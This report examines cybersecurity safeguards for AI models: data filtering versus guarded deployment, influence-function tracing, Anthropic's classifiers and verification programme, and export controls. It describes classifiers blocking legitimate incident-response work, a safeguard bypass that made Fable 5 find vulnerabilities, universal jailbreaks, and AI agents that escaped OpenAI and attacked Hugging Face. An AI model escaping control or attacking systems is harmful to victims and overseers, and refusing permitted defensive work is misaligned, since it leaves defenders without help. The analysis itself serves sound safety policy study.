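The results also fit a simpler explanation, that K3 was just a less capable model attempting a difficult task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 never gained full control either, and the UK AI Security Institute had previously estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones.

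An experiment could test the idea without settling what Moonshot did. Researchers would train one copy of a model on answers a stronger model wrote with its safeguards on, train another copy on answers it wrote with them off, and compare the copies' programming and exploit scores. If The Decoder is right about the mechanism, the first copy should match the second at programming but do worse at exploits. No such comparison seems to have been published.

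### Tracing behaviour back to documents

When a model does something unexpected, its developer will want to know which documents taught it to. The direct method is to remove a document, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every document. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the output being investigated. Each ∇L is a gradient, which describes how the loss on that text changes as the weights change, and H corrects for the curvature of the loss. Roughly, a document scores highly if training on it would move the weights in the same direction as training on the output.

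In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether such scores find the right documents. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed the sentences that contained it from the training data, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the model trained on all the data had learned it, the removed sentences had probably taught it. They then examined the ten sentences that each method ranked as most influential.

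For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten sentences came from the right set. For another, the best result was 30%, although a plain keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. Many of the other sentences were related to the fact, often mentioning only one of its two names, such as Paris but not France.

These were small models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In security, duplicates may make influential documents even harder to identify. The method considers one document at a time, and removing one of fifty copies of a vulnerability record would change very little. Each copy could therefore receive a low score even if together they taught the model about the flaw.

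Reddy and colleagues, several of whom work at the data-curation company DatologyAI, use a method that needs less computation because it leaves out the curvature correction and uses only the last four blocks of the network. It processed all 939,343 examples in a fine-tuning collection in about an hour on eight graphics processors. At that rate, a billion documents of similar length would take about 44 days on the same equipment. A large developer could shorten this by using more processors, so accuracy is probably a greater obstacle than computing time.

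They tested the method on emergent misalignment. They collected harmful answers from two models trained on insecure code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs by how closely their gradients matched those of the answers. Given one program of each kind, the method ranked the insecure one higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

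An imprecise method can still be useful for removing data in bulk. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a general fine-tuning collection that best matched unsafe answers. This lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' other abilities. The removed data included direct coding tasks that looked harmless, which a filter based on content would have kept.

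The method requires examples of the bad behaviour to trace its cause, so it is better at explaining problems testers have found than at revealing new ones. Chen and colleagues suggest using influence functions to choose which pretraining documents to filter. At the accuracy Sindlinger and colleagues measured for facts, about two-thirds of the highest-ranked sentences would not contain the fact the developer wanted to remove.

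## What does filtering cost defenders, compared with guarding the finished model?

Filtering out security material makes a model less skilled for everyone, even defenders who can prove who they are. Guarding a skilled model with classifiers and identity checks also obstructs defenders, sometimes badly, but the developer can correct mistakes and make exceptions. Guarding works only while the developer keeps the weights private. Anyone who runs a published model can leave out the classifiers, whereas restoring a skill that filtering removed takes at least some work.

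### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a good example of guarding because they are the same model with different safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that anyone can use Fable 5, but when its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the service tells the user. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic first offered it to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies.

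Anthropic reports that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of exploitation and other offensive tasks. The two products share their weights, so the safeguards account for the whole difference. No developer has reported such a large effect from filtering. In Moonshot's test, the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro still wrote working exploits for 81% of the targets. The tests differ, and each company measured its own product.

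### How the guard decides what to block

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a later model with nearly the same safeguards, describes a two-stage check. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained to recognise harmful security work, and the two results together determine whether the service blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks written by automated testers, with extra weight on long agent tasks.

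The classifiers sort security work into four categories, which Anthropic published for Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining extra privileges | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow in principle, but block a large fraction |
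| Benign | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests in the third row. It calls this a safety margin, meaning that a request must look very clearly safe to be allowed, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The developer of a data filter also trades precision against recall when choosing a threshold. But a developer can change a classifier's threshold at any time, while changing a data filter's threshold requires training another model.

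Fable 5 is also meant to refuse to look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Anthropic reasons that defenders should be free to find and fix flaws that many models can find. Moonshot used a similar standard when it tried to keep its open model behind the best available ones. Anthropic's rule denies ordinary defenders the skill that makes Fable 5 better than its rivals.

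### Legitimate work that the guard stopped

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. Suppose that security work makes up 4% of sessions and the guard interrupts three-quarters of them:

0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03

Only 3% of all sessions would be affected, yet a security team would find the model nearly unusable. The Decoder reports that Fable 5's frequent interventions drew heavy criticism.

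The best-documented complaint comes from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped agents attacked in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, work out the sequence of events and list the passwords and keys involved. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

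The first account did not name the hosted models. Fortune (2026) later reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses, so these refusals were mistakes by the company's own standard. They are understandable, because a record of an attack contains the same commands as an attack. Randolph Barr, a security chief quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, objected that the attacker's agent had no usage restrictions while the victim's investigation did.

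A filtered model might not have refused to help Hugging Face, but filtering could have weakened the knowledge it needed to recognise what the attacker's commands did. There seem to be no published tests of filtered models on incident response.

The incident is also a weak argument for publishing skilled models without restrictions. Hackers like open-weight models for the same reasons Hugging Face did. As Ding and Anderson point out, hackers can run these models on their own machines and change the settings. Hugging Face said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised having a capable model tested and ready before an attack, which is harder for a small organisation without the equipment to run one.

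The attacking agents had come from inside OpenAI. Fortune reports that they used a combination of models, including one that OpenAI had not yet released. Classifiers on a public service don't protect against a model that escapes from its developer's own tests. Filtering the training data would still apply in that case because it changes the model itself, although a company testing how dangerous its best model is might not want to filter that model's data.

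### Source code and compiled programs

When Anthropic released Opus 5 later in July, it relaxed one rule to let users at every level ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code that programmers write. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which is how companies usually sell software. Anthropic argues that people with the source code are more often defenders, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

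This rule of thumb is sensible but has exceptions. Attackers can read the source code of open-source software as easily as its maintainers can. A hospital that wants to check a medical device may have only the compiled program. Anthropic accepts that its filters will block some harmless requests like the hospital's.

The change probably helped a lot of people. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected roughly 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. The share of requests still blocked depends on how many Fable 5 blocked. Opus 5 would block 6% of a team's requests if Fable 5 blocked 40%, and 1.5% if Fable 5 blocked 10%.

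Anthropic also compared the two guards on samples of real security traffic. Opus 5's guard blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's, and its coverage of harmful requests was nearly the same. A language model classified which sessions were defensive, so the result depends on its classifications and on Anthropic's definitions.

The model's own refusal training seems to be a minor part of the problem. In tests without the production classifiers, Opus 5 refused only 0.09% of requests that touched on sensitive subjects but were acceptable to answer. Those requests covered many subjects besides security, so the rate for security questions may be higher.

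### Proving who you are

A guarded model allows its developer to treat people differently. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program, which reduces the safeguards for approved security professionals. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the programme has had three levels since October:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
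|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply a business registration and confirm that they follow certain security practices. Anthropic and the US government together review applications for the highest level. Some uses, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage, remain forbidden to everyone.

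The programme would have covered Hugging Face's investigation if the company had applied in time. The attacker moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and a decision on an application takes about two days at the fastest. Approved users generally have to let the service retain their data, which is awkward for an investigator whose files contain stolen passwords. Hugging Face counted keeping such data on its own machines as a benefit of using GLM-5.2.

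The requirements for the Red Team level favour established companies. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Independent researchers can't get that level, however skilled they are. These rules make it harder for a criminal to pose as a tester, but they also exclude some honest people.

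Anthropic also offers some of Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of vulnerabilities with suggested repairs. A person must approve each repair, and the customer can't tell the model to write an exploit. A detailed description of a flaw could still help an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they are entitled to scan.

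### When each design fails

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify several vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

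Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Members of Project Glasswing also lost access to Mythos 5, although nobody had accused them of anything. Anthropic then found in tests that several weaker models, including one from Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no new capability, and most of the harm came from the response to it.

Anthropic fixed the guard by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did. Developers are likely to accept more of these interruptions each time a weakness is found, because a missed attack embarrasses them publicly and a blocked defender usually doesn't.

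A worse failure would be a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work as if the safeguards weren't there. Anthropic says that outside testers found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks preventing them all is probably impossible. Fable 5 has the same weights as the stronger product, Mythos 5, so anyone who found a universal jailbreak would have access to nearly everything Mythos 5 can do.

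The table compares the two designs.

| | Less skilled model for everyone | Skilled model behind a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses | Every user who needs the skill | Mostly people who do security work without approval |
| How a defender regains the skill | Retrain the model or supply the missing documents | Apply to the developer |
| How the design fails | The model learns the skill anyway, or someone restores it | A jailbreak exposes the full skill |
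| How the developer repairs it | Train a new version, without being able to recall published copies | Change the classifier or close accounts |
| After release of the weights | The skill stays missing until someone restores it | The classifiers and identity checks no longer apply |

Filtering that hinders attackers also tends to hinder defenders, because both need many of the same skills. Moonshot's filtering seems to have had only a small effect on K3.1 Pro, so it made little difference to either penetration testers or attackers. A filter strong enough to stop attackers would also seriously hinder testers. Tencent filters more selectively to avoid this, but its Hy4 model may still be less useful for authorised attacks.

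The balance may also get worse for defenders after release. An attacker has a strong reason to retrain a filtered model to restore what was removed, or to download a version that someone else has retrained. A hospital's IT staff probably won't do either, so they could have the weaker model while attackers use the restored one.

### A filtered version for the public and a full version for trusted users

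Rathi and Radford suggest combining the two designs. A company that keeps its weights private could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version that has the knowledge filtered out of the public one. Anthropic already separates public and trusted users but gives both groups the same weights. Under Rathi and Radford's proposal, someone who got past the public model's safeguards would reach a model with less cybersecurity skill.

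The obvious way to make the two versions is to train twice, which doubles the cost of pretraining. Rathi and Radford think this is unnecessary. In their experiments, most of the gains from filtering came early, so they expect that a developer could train the dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently. If pretraining costs C and the extra training takes a fraction r of that, then

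total cost = C × (1 + r)

If pretraining cost $100 million, a complete second run would bring the total to $200 million, while an r of 5% would bring it to $105 million. Nobody seems to have published r for a leading model. Restoring skill at writing exploits would probably take practice in RL environments as well as more text. The company would also have to repeat the later training and safety tests for each version, and formulas like this one leave out those costs.

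Filtering might make the finished model easier to guard. Rathi and Radford expect that a capable model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason at length to work out a dangerous answer. A classifier would then have much more text to examine before the model finished.

On the other hand, their medical experiments suggest that filtering a model might make it harder for a guard to make fine distinctions. In the filtered models, their probes distinguished medical text from other text nearly as well as in the unfiltered one, but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. If security works the same way, a probe could detect that a request was about security but not reliably distinguish an attack from an investigation of one, which would make Hugging Face's problem harder to fix.

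The filtering method also affects later refusal training. After refusal training on medical questions, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, while models trained with token filtering did not.

### Could the same tools serve censorship?

The methods that filter exploit write-ups out of training data can just as easily remove accounts of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers who improve such methods are unintentionally helping censors. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies begin by removing "problematic" information from training data and building lists of forbidden keywords. Some Western models also give censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to government influence over the Chinese text available for training.

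The objection is strongest against filtering because users can't easily see what is missing. A refusal shows users that the company is withholding something, but a model that never learned about an event may give a vague or wrong answer with no sign that someone removed the facts.

Censors don't depend on better filters. In Ball and Hackemann's own comparison, filtering pretraining data takes more computing power and expertise than any other method they examine, and it requires access to the whole training process. Hidden instructions and output classifiers are much cheaper and easier to change. China's internet regulator reportedly already requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. If defenders gave up security filters, censors would still have all of these other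 methods, some of which are also used to guard finished models.

That reply doesn't excuse secrecy about filters. Ball and Hackemann don't want to halt this research, but they call for better auditing and for competition between models from different developers. A developer could help by publishing the categories it removes, its rules for borderline cases and samples that outsiders can check. This should be relatively easy in cybersecurity, because much of the removed material is already public. Without such details from Moonshot, outsiders can't tell how much ordinary defensive writing its filter removed.

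### Rules in China, the United States and Europe

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that could affect both designs. The Indian Express reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware and restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that the plan was still a draft, and that models the government considers "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad.

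A company that publishes weights can't control which countries they reach, so the draft rules give it a reason to filter its training data before release. Keeping the weights private might not satisfy the rules if they also limit hosted services abroad. The restriction on tools for finding vulnerabilities could be a particular problem for defenders outside China. The final wording will determine whether a general-purpose model that can find flaws, such as Hy4, counts as one of these tools.

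The United States has no comparable rule on training data, but its June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that guarding a finished model also carries a legal risk. A government can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, including for the defenders who rely on it, but it can't cut off access to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice mentions data filtering as a possible safeguard, but its example concerns a model's propensities, not its knowledge of hacking. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the code among the rules that its compliance framework covers. Anthropic relies mainly on guarding its finished models to limit what the strongest ones do for attackers.
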